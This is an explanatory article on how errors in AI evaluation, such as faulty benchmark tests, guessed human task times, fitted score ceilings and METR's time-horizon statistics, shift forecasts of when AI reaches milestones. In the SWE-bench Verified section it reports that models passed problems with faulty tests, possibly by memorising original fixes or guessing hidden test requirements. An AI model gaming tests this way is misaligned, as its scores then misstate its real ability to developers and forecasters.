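# How measurement errors in AI evaluation affect forecasts of AI timelines

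## From benchmark scores to forecast dates

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI systems will reach some level of ability, such as doing the work of AI researchers or most paid jobs. Some forecasters survey experts, and some base their forecasts on the computing power used in training. Many of the best-known forecasts of 2025 and 2026 instead extrapolate from past progress, measured largely by benchmark results.

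A benchmark is a set of tasks together with a grader, which decides whether an answer counts as correct. The grader can be a test script, an answer key, a human or another AI model. Scores on a new benchmark usually start low. Developers then improve their models until the scores reach 100% or stall at a level where only errors in the benchmark itself prevent a perfect score. David Rein, a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, calls this level a "noise ceiling" in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a 2025 podcast interview.

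An AI system attempts a benchmark's tasks, and a grader marks each attempt. The marks add up to a score. A statistical model converts the score, or the scores on many benchmarks, into an estimate of capability on a scale wide enough for both weak and strong systems. The forecaster plots these estimates against the systems' release dates and fits a trend. The forecaster then judges which point on the scale amounts to a milestone, such as an AI that can do a month of a programmer's work. The forecast is the date on which the trend line reaches that point.

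The last steps can also start from other measurements. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) began with METR's estimate that the AI company Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. They concluded that, barring a deliberate slowdown, a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They use this term for the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI.

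Mistakes that evaluators make early in this chain can carry through to the forecast. Faulty tests and answer keys keep even a perfect system from scoring 100%. Many capability estimates rely on human completion times, which are so expensive to collect for long tasks that evaluators often have to guess them. Evaluators also prefer tasks that a script can grade cheaply, and AI companies can train their models on the same kinds of tasks.

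Nobody can yet check whether a forecast is too early or too late for a milestone that still lies ahead, but we can work out how far a given measurement error moves the forecast date from where correct measurements would put it. An error that makes AI look more capable than it is moves the date earlier, and an error that hides capability moves it later.

### METR's time horizon

A single benchmark is a poor basis for a long trend because its tasks tend to be similar in difficulty. It can't track progress from GPT-2, which would fail every task on a hard benchmark, to a current model, which would pass every task on an easy one. The non-profit METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) addressed this by using the time a person needs for a task as the measure of its difficulty. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, most of them in software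 engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person seconds, such as picking which of four files most likely contains a password. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another took 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics chips took eight hours.

METR obtained these lengths from human baselines, which are timed attempts by skilled people. Its own staff did the baselines for the shortest tasks, and outside professionals with about five years' experience on average did the rest. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, or a researcher's estimate where METR had no usable baseline. AI agents then attempted each task about eight times, and METR reduced every result to success or failure.

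For each AI model, METR fits a curve that predicts the probability of success, p, from the human time t:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The fit produces two numbers per model, h and β. When a task's length t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon, the time humans take to complete tasks that the model completes half the time. The parameter β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

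For an invented model with h = 4 hours and β = 1, using natural logarithms, the formula simplifies to p = 4/(4 + t), with t in hours. The model has an 80% chance of success at a one-hour task, 50% at a four-hour task and 20% at a sixteen-hour task. Its time horizon is therefore four hours at a 50% success threshold and one hour at an 80% threshold. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the general formula for the horizon at success threshold p as h(1/p − 1)^(1/β).

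A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours, which AI agents usually finish much faster. The 50% success rate is an average across such tasks, and an AI may do much better or worse on a particular one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

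Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons of the leading models released from 2019 to early 2025 on a logarithmic scale and found a nearly straight line. The horizon doubled about every seven months (212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days). *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that the horizons are estimated without using release dates, so the exponential growth is an empirical finding rather than a product of the method.

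Kwa and colleagues chose a horizon of 167 hours, one month of human working time, as their milestone because they reasoned that an AI with this horizon could write large software applications, and that new employees begin to produce value for their employer after roughly a month. Extending the trend gave a central date of late 2029, with an 80% interval from late 2028 to early 2031. The trend appeared faster among the few models from 2024 and 2025, which would bring the date forward by about two and a half years. By September 2025, Rein thought, with very low confidence, that a doubling time of four months had been the better predictor since 2024.

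### Errors in level

Suppose the true horizon today is h and it doubles every D months. After m months it will be h × 2^(m/D), so it reaches a target H after

m = D × log2(H/h)

months. Now suppose that the measurements overstate every horizon by the same factor k. The forecaster starts from k × h instead of h, and the calculation gives D × log2(H/h) − D × log2(k). The forecast is therefore early by

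D × log2(k)

months. The target H has dropped out, so the shift is the same for a near milestone as for a distant one. If the measurements understate the horizons, k is below 1, the logarithm is negative and the forecast is late.

| Factor by which every horizon is too high | Forecast early by, at a four-month doubling time | Forecast early by, at a seven-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 months | 7 months |
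| 10 | 13 months | 23 months |
| 33 | 20 months | 35 months |

The factor of 33 comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with the horizon OpenAI found on its own internal work, both at 80% success. Forecasters can also be off by a large factor when they apply a horizon measured on one kind of work to another. METR's note on the limits of time horizons (2026) reports that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use than on software tasks. At a four-month doubling time, someone who used the software figure to date the automation of visual computer work would be 21 to 27 months early.

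The choice of success threshold shifts the date in the same way, although it isn't a measurement error. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons but doubled at nearly the same rate, every 213 days. If horizons double every seven months, a forecaster who requires 80% reliability should therefore expect AI to reach any given horizon about 16 months later than one who accepts 50%.

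In its March 2025 summary of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR argued that the trend is steep enough to make forecasts fairly robust even to large measurement errors, since an error of a factor of 10 changes the arrival date by only about two years (23 months in the table). Kwa and colleagues gave a similar example based on OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes, eight doublings short of a work-month. At the doubling time they assumed, 218 days, the wait would be 4.8 years. Halving o1's horizon would add 0.6 years to that wait, while doubling the doubling time would add 4.8 years.

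The argument is sound for errors that affect all models equally, but it is less reassuring as the target gets closer. An error of two years is tolerable in a forecast that looks almost five years ahead. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours, with wide error bars, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. At a four-month doubling time, horizons would grow from 12 hours to a work-month in 15 months, and a tenfold error in the measured horizon would shift that date by 13 months.

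### Errors in slope

As the o1 example shows, METR's argument does not cover errors that grow or shrink as models improve. These errors change the slope of the trend, so they affect the predicted length of every future doubling. Going from 12 hours to 167 hours takes log2(167/12), or about 3.8, doublings. That is 15 months at a four-month doubling time and 27 months at a seven-month doubling time. If a forecaster assumes four months when the truth is seven, the forecast will be nearly a year too early. For a work-year of 2,000 hours, which is 7.4 doublings from 12 hours, it will be 22 months too early.

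Kwa and colleagues found a slope error of this kind when they repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects. Contractors had estimated how long each fix should take an engineer who already knows the code. METR had its own baseliners, who did not know the code, attempt a few of the tasks. Four tasks labeled "under 15 minutes" took them 33 minutes on average, but METR had converted that label to 4 minutes. Two tasks labeled as taking one to four hours took 132 minutes, close to the converted figure of 120. Compared with the baseliners' times, the converted labels understated the easy tasks by a factor of eight and the harder ones only slightly.

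Weak models can solve only the easy tasks, so their measured horizons were much too short. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of under a minute on SWE-bench Verified and of more than six minutes on METR's own suite. The strongest model in the comparison, o1, had a slightly longer horizon on SWE-bench Verified than on METR's tasks. SWE-bench Verified therefore gave a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 104 days for 2024 models on METR's suite. Since o1 is eight doublings away from a horizon of one work-month, the shorter doubling time moves the forecast nine months earlier. Six timed tasks are weak evidence for the explanation, but the direction of the distortion is fairly clear.

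METR argues in its note on the limits of time horizons that such errors cannot change the long-run trend much, because its task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13.3 doublings. If evaluators rate the longest tasks at twice their true length and the shortest correctly, 12.3 of those doublings are real, and a measured doubling time of seven months should have been 7.6.

A trend fitted only to recent models is much more sensitive to measurement error. The rise from one hour to 12 hours is 3.6 doublings. If the 12 hours should have been six, the rise is only 2.6 doublings, and a measured doubling time of four months should have been about five and a half. The forecast also starts from too high a level. Together the two mistakes put a work-month 15 months away instead of 27, so a factor-of-two error confined to the long tasks shifts the forecast by almost a year instead of the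 four months in the table. METR acknowledges in its note that most of the longer tasks have no baselines, so it could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025, a point it credits to Tom Cunningham, a METR colleague.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) suggests that ordinary uncertainty about human times does less harm than this. The reanalysis carried that uncertainty through to the horizons and the trend, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves changed by a factor of 2.3 in either direction when the human times contained a systematic error as large as the spread between people. At a four-month doubling time, that factor shifts a forecast date by about five months, while a 10% error in slope over 3.8 doublings shifts it by only a month and a half. One untested possibility is that METR gave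 its harder tasks to stronger baseliners, which would make those tasks look too short, the newest models look too weak, and the forecast dates too late.

The preference for gradable tasks could produce either kind of error. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks for "messiness", which includes unclear feedback and irreversible mistakes. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but on tasks of under an hour their success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both the messier and the tidier group, which looks like an error in level. However, no task in the suite scored above 8 out of 16 for messiness, and they estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

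Some evidence also suggests a difference in slope. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers, and warned that other work may not have sped up as much. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), exponential growth continued for some capabilities, while models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. This weakness is again a difference in level, and only repeated measurements on tasks that call for judgement could establish that models are improving more slowly at them.

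Even a perfectly measured trend would leave the forecaster with assumptions to make about what comes next. One is that a doubling always represents the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI between two and 30 minutes of human time, so that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. A trend fitted mainly to models on that easy stretch would be too steep for the stretch that follows. Another assumption is that the line stays straight. An AI that could do everything human experts can would have an infinite horizon, so growth should at some point become faster than exponential, and METR's note says that varying one parameter for this in the AI Futures Project's model moves the date of its Automated Coder milestone between 2028 and 2050. (The milestone is the point at which a leading AI company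 would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs.)

The target horizon is also uncertain. METR measured its original trend using only self-contained tasks, while most months-long human projects involve working with other people. In its note, METR says these tasks cannot show whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone, or only with the feedback that a manager would give a human.

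## Score ceilings in S-curve forecasts of benchmark completion

A time horizon can grow without limit, but the score on most benchmarks cannot go above 100%. Scores therefore tend to follow an S-curve. They rise slowly while models fail almost everything, then quickly, then slowly again when only the hardest or faultiest items remain. To predict when models will complete a benchmark, forecasters often fit a logistic curve to the best scores so far:

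s(t) = L/(1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

Here s(t) is the best score at time t, L is the level at which the curve flattens out, and k sets how steep the curve is. At the midpoint, t0, the score is half of L and rises fastest. L should equal the benchmark's score ceiling, which is the highest score a perfect system could get. Faulty items can keep this ceiling below 100%.

Solving the formula for the date at which models reach a score s gives

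t = t0 + (1/k) × ln(s/(L − s))

The forecast date depends on the ceiling L through the gap L − s, where s is the target score. A small change in L can halve or close this gap when the target is just below the ceiling, but makes little proportional difference when the target is far below it. With k at 0.116 per month, lowering the ceiling from 100% to 99% delays a score of 50% by five days and a score of 95% by almost two months.

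Suppose the best scores on a benchmark were 50%, 70% and 80% at half-year intervals. Taking ln(s/(L − s)) of each score s, where L is the ceiling, turns the S-curve into a straight line, which the forecaster can fit by least squares. If L is 100%, the three values are 0, 0.85 and 1.39. The fitted line rises by 0.69 every half-year and reaches 2.94, the value for 95%, about 13 months after the last score.

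Suppose that 15% of the items have faulty tests that no correct answer can pass, so that L is 85%. The values become 0.36, 1.54 and 2.77, and the line rises by 1.21 every half-year. On this curve, models will solve 95% of the fairly graded items within about a month, at a raw score of just under 81%. The raw score will never reach 95%, because it cannot exceed 85%.

| Assumed ceiling | Models solve 95% of fairly graded items | Raw score reaches 90% | Raw score reaches 95% |
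|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | after 13 months | after 7 months | after 13 months |
| 95% | after 9 months | after 9 months | never |
| 90% | after 5 months | never | never |
| 85% | after 1 month | never | never |

A forecaster who assumes a ceiling of 100% when it is really 85% will therefore predict dates that are too early for the score and too late for the capability. AI timelines are about capability, so unnoticed faulty items tend to make timeline forecasts too late.

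Forecasters usually have to assume a value for the ceiling, L, because estimates of it from the scores are sensitive to measurement error. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 85.6% passes exactly through all three points, but the ceiling would be 91% if the last score had been 82%, and 81% if it had been 78%. On a benchmark of 500 items, a score of 80% has a standard error of 1.8 points, so chance alone could produce differences of this size. Scores from the early part of the curve contain even less information about the ceiling, because a logistic curve far below its ceiling looks almost exactly like an exponential.

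### RE-Bench in the AI 2027 forecast

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), published with the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, included a fit of this kind. It predicted when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods started from the date when AI would score 1.5 on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning tasks from METR. METR scales the scores so that the code supplied with a task gets 0 and an expert's solution gets 1. A very good solution can score above 1, so the ceiling depends on how much the code can be improved and is little affected by faulty grading.

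METR's researchers estimated the highest achievable score for each task, and the midpoints of these estimates average 1.67. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed a higher ceiling of about 2.0 and modeled their uncertainty about it as a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.25. The best AI score at the time was about 0.6, and their curve reached 1.5 sometime in 2026. Changing the ceiling by 0.25 moved this date by about half a year, which they considered a small effect.

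The effect is lopsided, however. If k stays the same, the wait from 0.6 to 1.5 is 12% shorter with a ceiling of 2.25 than with 2.0, but 26% longer with a ceiling of 1.75 and 42% longer with METR's 1.67. (Refitting the curve would make it steeper at the lower ceilings and offset part of this.)

In June 2025 the blogger and physicist titotal criticized the fit in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. When titotal let an algorithm choose the ceiling, the curve showed RE-Bench scores already close to it. titotal did not believe this result, but used it to show that nobody can estimate a logistic curve's ceiling until the data are clearly past the midpoint. Lifland and Jurkovic had tried only ceilings well above their target score of 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, their method would have predicted that AI never reaches the target. In its reply, the AI Futures Project agreed that the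 ceiling was a guess, but thought that guessing was better than fitting no curve.

Scores since then support a ceiling well above 0.6. A review by Epoch AI gives the best RE-Bench score as 0.61 at the end of 2024 and 1.13 a year later, although the second figure covers only five of the seven tasks. A logistic curve through these two points reaches 1.5 in about October 2026 if the ceiling is 2.0, and in about February 2027 if it is 1.67. Even with scores past the expert baseline, the choice between these two reasonable ceilings moves the date by four months. A ceiling of 1.4 also fits both scores, and under it the curve would never reach 1.5. In 2025, the median date given by 13 forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus was 31 March 2027 (*When will an AI achieve an score of 1.5 or higher*, 2025).

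The ceiling had little influence on the published date for a superhuman coder because, as titotal discovered, the simulation did not use the fitted curve. It drew the date for a score of 1.5 from ranges the forecasters set by judgement. Lifland's 80% range ran from September 2025 to January 2031 and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026, whereas the curve gave early 2026 to early 2027. A half-year difference would also have been small next to the rest of the calculation, since Lifland's median guesses for the steps from a score of 1.5 to a superhuman coder add up to more than 42 months of progress at the 2024 rate. When the group replaced this model at the end of 2025, other changes moved the forecast for full automation of coding three to five years later, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

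### A ceiling fitted to METR's time horizons

A time horizon has no built-in maximum, but a forecaster can still fit an S-curve to it. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted one to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and estimated its ceiling from the data. The midpoint of their curve fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. Kwa and colleagues had also considered an S-curve, but placed its midpoint far in the future.

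Ge and colleagues present this curve to show that a plateau fits the data about as well as exponential growth does, not as a forecast. The curve still implies a ceiling, however. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, and GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, came out two months after the midpoint of this one. The ceiling must therefore be lower than about twice GPT-5's horizon, or roughly four and a half hours. If the curve were right, AI would never reach the one-month horizon that Kwa and colleagues chose as their milestone.

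Claude Opus 4.6 came out in the same month as the paper, and METR measured its horizon at about 12 hours. The error bars are wide, but the true horizon would be below the ceiling only if METR had overstated it by a factor of more than two and a half.

The early midpoint is probably largely due to how Ge and colleagues measured the fit. They minimised squared errors in the horizons themselves, whereas METR fits its trend to the logarithms. On their scale, misjudging GPT-5's horizon by 10% is an error of about 14 minutes. Putting GPT-3's two-second horizon at 20 seconds is an error of only 0.3 minutes, which counts about 2,000 times less once squared. The curve therefore mostly reflects a handful of models from 2025, whose horizons rose by similar amounts from one model to the next. On a logarithmic scale, the earlier models count as much as the later ones, and their horizons double steadily.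 Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for their S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential, but acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because METR did not try to minimise this quantity.

Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to dismiss because it stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so the result for Claude Opus 4.6 cannot distinguish the two. The model multiplies two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for step-by-step reasoning, which developers began to train into models in 2024. The midpoints of the curves fall in November 2024 and June 2026, respectively. They prove that a product of several S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints keeps growing until the last midpoint has passed and then levels off. On this view, the exponential trend continues only as long as researchers keep finding advances as important as reasoning.

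### Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified

Faulty items matter far more on SWE-bench Verified, the 500 software problems on which Kwa and colleagues had repeated their analysis. In early 2025, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues) predicted scores on this benchmark, RE-Bench and Cybench, a collection of tasks from professional hacking competitions.

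Each forecast had two steps. First, a straight line predicted a model's Chatbot Arena rating from its release date. Chatbot Arena is a website where people vote on which of two AI answers is better. A logistic curve then converted the rating into a benchmark score, with an assumed ceiling of 100% for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench and 1.67 for RE-Bench. In a comparison of six methods on past results for 38 models, this one came second, with a typical error of 9.5 percentage points for leading models. The best method had an error of 8.2 points but needed benchmark results that were not available for every leading model.

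| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026 | Best score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.13 |

The first two forecasts assume that developers work hard to get the best performance out of each model. The RE-Bench forecast doesn't, because no results from such efforts were public. The outcomes come from Epoch AI's review.

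The ceiling cannot explain the RE-Bench error. A score of 0.73 is less than halfway to 1.67, and in that range the exact value of L makes little difference. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method ignored the recent advance of models that reason for longer before they answer, so their forecasts might be too conservative. They expected AI to match the expert baseline on RE-Bench around December 2026, about a year later than it did. Only the forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, and it was the one closest to its assumed ceiling.

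Other forecasters made the same mistake. At the start of 2025 the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked its readers to predict the best benchmark scores at the end of the year, and 421 people replied. Their median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%. Some argued that scores rise quickly in the steep part of the S-curve and should end near a saturation point of about 90%. The median forecast was accurate or too low on most of the survey's other benchmarks.

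In its review of the survey, Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had held scores down to 81%. It cited analyses that put the share of faulty problems at 5 to 10%, and noted that the models it had tested had together solved 87% of the problems. Epoch AI found the shortfall slightly puzzling and suggested that it might be due to chance.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives a better explanation. OpenAI examined the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and a second team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution does not need. For example, one test fails any solution that lacks a function called "get_annotation", which the problem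 description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

These percentages amount to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them, the ceiling would be 83.6%. The best model at the end of 2025 would then have reached 97% of the ceiling, and no model could have reached the forecast of 88%. The forecasters would have been too optimistic about the score while underestimating how many of the fair problems AI could solve.

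But models did pass many of the faulty problems. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one case, the model's written reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the problem description omitted, and linked it to a particular version of the software. The problems come from public code, and every model that OpenAI checked could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions word for word. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

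The audit came out on 23 February 2026, after the best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. A logistic curve through those two scores reaches 90% in about March 2027 if the ceiling is 100%, and never reaches it if the ceiling is 83.6%. Both predictions were wrong within two months. Inside Job's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9% in April, almost nine points above the next model. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 95.0% by June and that the testing company vals.ai confirmed the score. Pimpale and colleagues had assumed a perfect benchmark, but their central date for a score of 90%, March 2026, was only about a month early.

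Claude Mythos Preview failed only about 30 of the 500 problems, so it must have passed at least 50 of the 82 that OpenAI had found faulty. It may have memorised the original fixes from its training data, or it may have become better at guessing what the hidden tests required. In either case, the jump in its score would overstate its improvement at ordinary programming. Memorised solutions make a forecast too early, and faulty tests make it too late. On SWE-bench Verified, both errors are large enough that a forecaster cannot tell from the score alone which one dominates.

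### Estimating the ceiling

By early 2026, a forecaster could have estimated the ceiling of SWE-bench Verified in several ways.

| Method | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| Highest score at the end of 2025 | 80.9% |
| OpenAI's audit, if no model can pass a faulty problem | 83.6% |
| Problems that at least one model solved in Epoch AI's tests | 87% |
| Epoch AI's estimate that 5–10% of problems are faulty | 90–95% |

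Only the top of the last range is compatible with the 95.0% that Claude Fable 5 reached. The highest score and the share of problems solved at least once are lower limits on the ceiling, since a new model can solve problems that no earlier model did. The audit estimates how high a model could score if it knew nothing about the hidden tests. That figure is more useful for judging programming ability, but models that have seen the solutions can exceed it. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, which still gives the estimate of 5 to 10%.

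Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for ceilings across 60 text benchmarks. For each one they took the best score, s1, and the fifth-best, s5, and compared the difference with its standard error, SE:

R = (s1 − s5)/SE

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the top five models' scores are so similar that chance could explain the differences. It was at least 0.7, the study's threshold for a high value, for 29 of the 60 benchmarks. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant. Keeping the test items secret made no clear difference, though only four benchmarks in the sample had secret items. Forty benchmarks had documented faults, such as wrong answers or items that had leaked into training data. These benchmarks were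 more often saturated, but they were also older, so the faults may not be the cause.

The index doesn't show where the ceiling is. Akhtar and colleagues use the highest observed score as a stand-in for it, and they point out that the top models can also bunch together well below the ceiling, which they call stagnation. SWE-bench Verified shows how hard it is to tell stagnation from a ceiling. Their formula gives a low value, 0.12, for the April 2026 scores that Inside Job lists, but 0.75 if Claude Mythos Preview is left out. A forecaster who did this calculation shortly before that model appeared would have concluded that the benchmark was nearly exhausted, when the best score was about to rise by nine points.

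The result also depends on how the standard error is calculated. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself, so that very large benchmarks don't look unsaturated just because of their size. Using the full count of 500 lowers the index for SWE-bench Verified without Claude Mythos Preview from 0.75 to below 0.01. When Akhtar and colleagues tested this change, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation class, out of five, although their ranking stayed much the same. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one has reached its limit.

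A benchmark that really is near its ceiling can hide a large difference in ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports that many of the benchmarks first used to compare Claude Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were close to their maximum scores, which obscured how much better Mythos Preview was at writing programs that exploit security flaws. A forecaster who relied on those benchmarks would have seen little progress and predicted too late a date.

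A more direct approach is to fit the ceiling and then test it on models released later. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this for six benchmarks in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, using results from about 7,000 model versions, most with publicly available weights. Their S-curve relates scores to the computation used in pretraining rather than to release date. They fitted it to the 98th percentile of scores so that a few outliers would not determine its height. If the curve is right, about 2% of later models at any given level of pretraining computation should score above it.

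They divided the models into four periods between mid-2022 and March 2025, fitted the curve to one period and tested it on the next. On four of the six benchmarks, which cover scientific knowledge, general knowledge and several kinds of reasoning, the share of later models above the curve was within two percentage points of the expected 2%. On difficult competition mathematics, too many later models scored above the curve. When they tested another 2,400 models released up to March 2026, the earlier curves still marked the upper limit on most of the benchmarks, and mathematics was again the main exception.

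These limits show the scores developers could reach with a given amount of computation and the training methods of the time. A larger model or a better method can exceed them, unlike a score ceiling caused by faulty items. In a separate analysis, Zhang and colleagues estimated the limit for models with 13 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Between the start and end of their data, it rose from 3% to 94% in mathematics and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge in many subjects. Larger models continued to do better on MMLU-Pro.

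A forecaster who mistakes such a temporary limit for the benchmark's ceiling will predict that scores are about to stop rising, and their forecast dates will be too late. Tests on later models reveal the mistake only after those models pass the supposed ceiling. Auditing the items that models fail can help sooner, because it shows how many of the failures come from flaws in the benchmark.

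## Claude Opus 4.6 and progress beyond the hardest tasks in METR's suite

Time horizons have no ceiling, but they become very uncertain when a model nears the top of METR's task suite, where no task takes a person more than 30 hours. This happened with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR published on 20 February 2026. Aigazine gives the first estimate as about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from six hours to nearly 98. On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in its statistical method, according to the log on its measurement page. The estimate fell to 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

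The suite had 228 tasks, but most were too easy to reveal much about a model as strong as Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra counted 19 with an estimated length of more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that adding or removing a single task could have moved the original figure to about eight or 20 hours. At a four-month doubling time, the difference between those figures shifts a forecast by five months. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the suite as "nearly saturated".

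The full interval changes the forecast even more. At the same doubling time, horizons would reach a work-month in 20 months instead of 15 if the true horizon is now 5.3 hours, and in only five months if it is 66 hours. A forecast that starts from this one measurement could give any date from July 2026 to October 2027, even if the forecaster knows the doubling time exactly.

### How the curve determines the upper limit

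METR's formula implies that the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) fall by the same factor each time a task's length doubles. For a model in the middle of the range, the suite has many tasks shorter than the model's horizon and many longer. The model solves most of the shorter ones and fails most of the longer ones, so any reasonable curve has to cross 50% in between.

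A very strong model fails few tasks of any length, so the fit extrapolates its 50% horizon from how quickly its success rate declines among tasks it usually solves. Suppose a suite ends at four hours, and a model solves 90% of the one-hour tasks and 75% of the four-hour tasks. Its odds of success fall from 9 to 3, so making a task four times longer divides the odds by three. Making it four times longer again, to 16 hours, would lower the odds to 1, or a 50% chance, so that is the fitted horizon.

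| Success on four-hour tasks | Fitted 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 70% | 9.5 hours |
| 75% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 43 hours |

If the suite has 20 four-hour tasks, solving two more of them raises the success rate from 70% to 80% and more than quadruples the estimated horizon. All three horizons assume that the odds of success keep falling at the same rate beyond four hours. If they fall faster, the true horizon is shorter, but no result from this suite could show it.

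METR's suite is less extreme than this example because it contains tasks longer than 12 hours, though very few. METR calculates its interval by drawing many random samples of task families, tasks and attempts from its data and fitting the curve to each sample. Some samples leave out several of the long tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 failed, and these samples give very long horizons. The many shorter tasks make very short horizons unlikely. As a result, the lower limit is a little under half the estimate, while the upper limit is five and a half times the estimate and more than twice the length of the longest task.

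### Barry's reanalysis

*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a research note Alexander Barry wrote for METR in March 2026, examines how much the results depend on the statistical method. It begins with a mistake that METR had just corrected. When fitting the horizon h and slope β to a model's results, METR's software had applied a penalty for large values of β. This penalty, a common technique called regularization, made every curve slightly too flat.

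For a strong model, most of the data come from tasks shorter than its horizon. A flatter curve through those high success rates reaches 50% at longer tasks, so the estimated horizon is too long. For a weak model, most tasks are longer than its horizon, and a flatter curve through its low success rates reaches 50% only at very short tasks, so the estimate is too short. Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. At a four-month doubling time, a 20% reduction delays a forecast by just over a month. The penalty had also made growth look slightly too fast, because it raised the estimates for strong models and lowered them for weak ones.

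Failures on very easy tasks also flatten the curve, and the correction did not change that. AI models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them. METR scores a curve by the logarithm of the probability it gave to each result, so unlikely results count heavily. A failure with a predicted chance of one in 1,000 counts three times as much against the curve as one with a predicted chance of one in ten. The best-scoring curve is therefore flatter, because a flatter curve gives failures on easy tasks a higher probability, and it crosses 50% at a longer task length.

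Barry demonstrated the effect by changing every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The altered data describe a better model than the real Claude Opus 4.6, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled. Other models' 50% horizons hardly changed, probably because those models were further from the top of the suite and had more failures on long tasks to constrain the fitted curve.

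Barry then tried 11 alternative methods. One multiplied every predicted chance of success by 0.995, so that even the easiest task had at least a 0.5% predicted chance of failure. Others used curves that approach 100% more slowly, or dropped the formula and averaged the success rates of tasks with similar lengths. The reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

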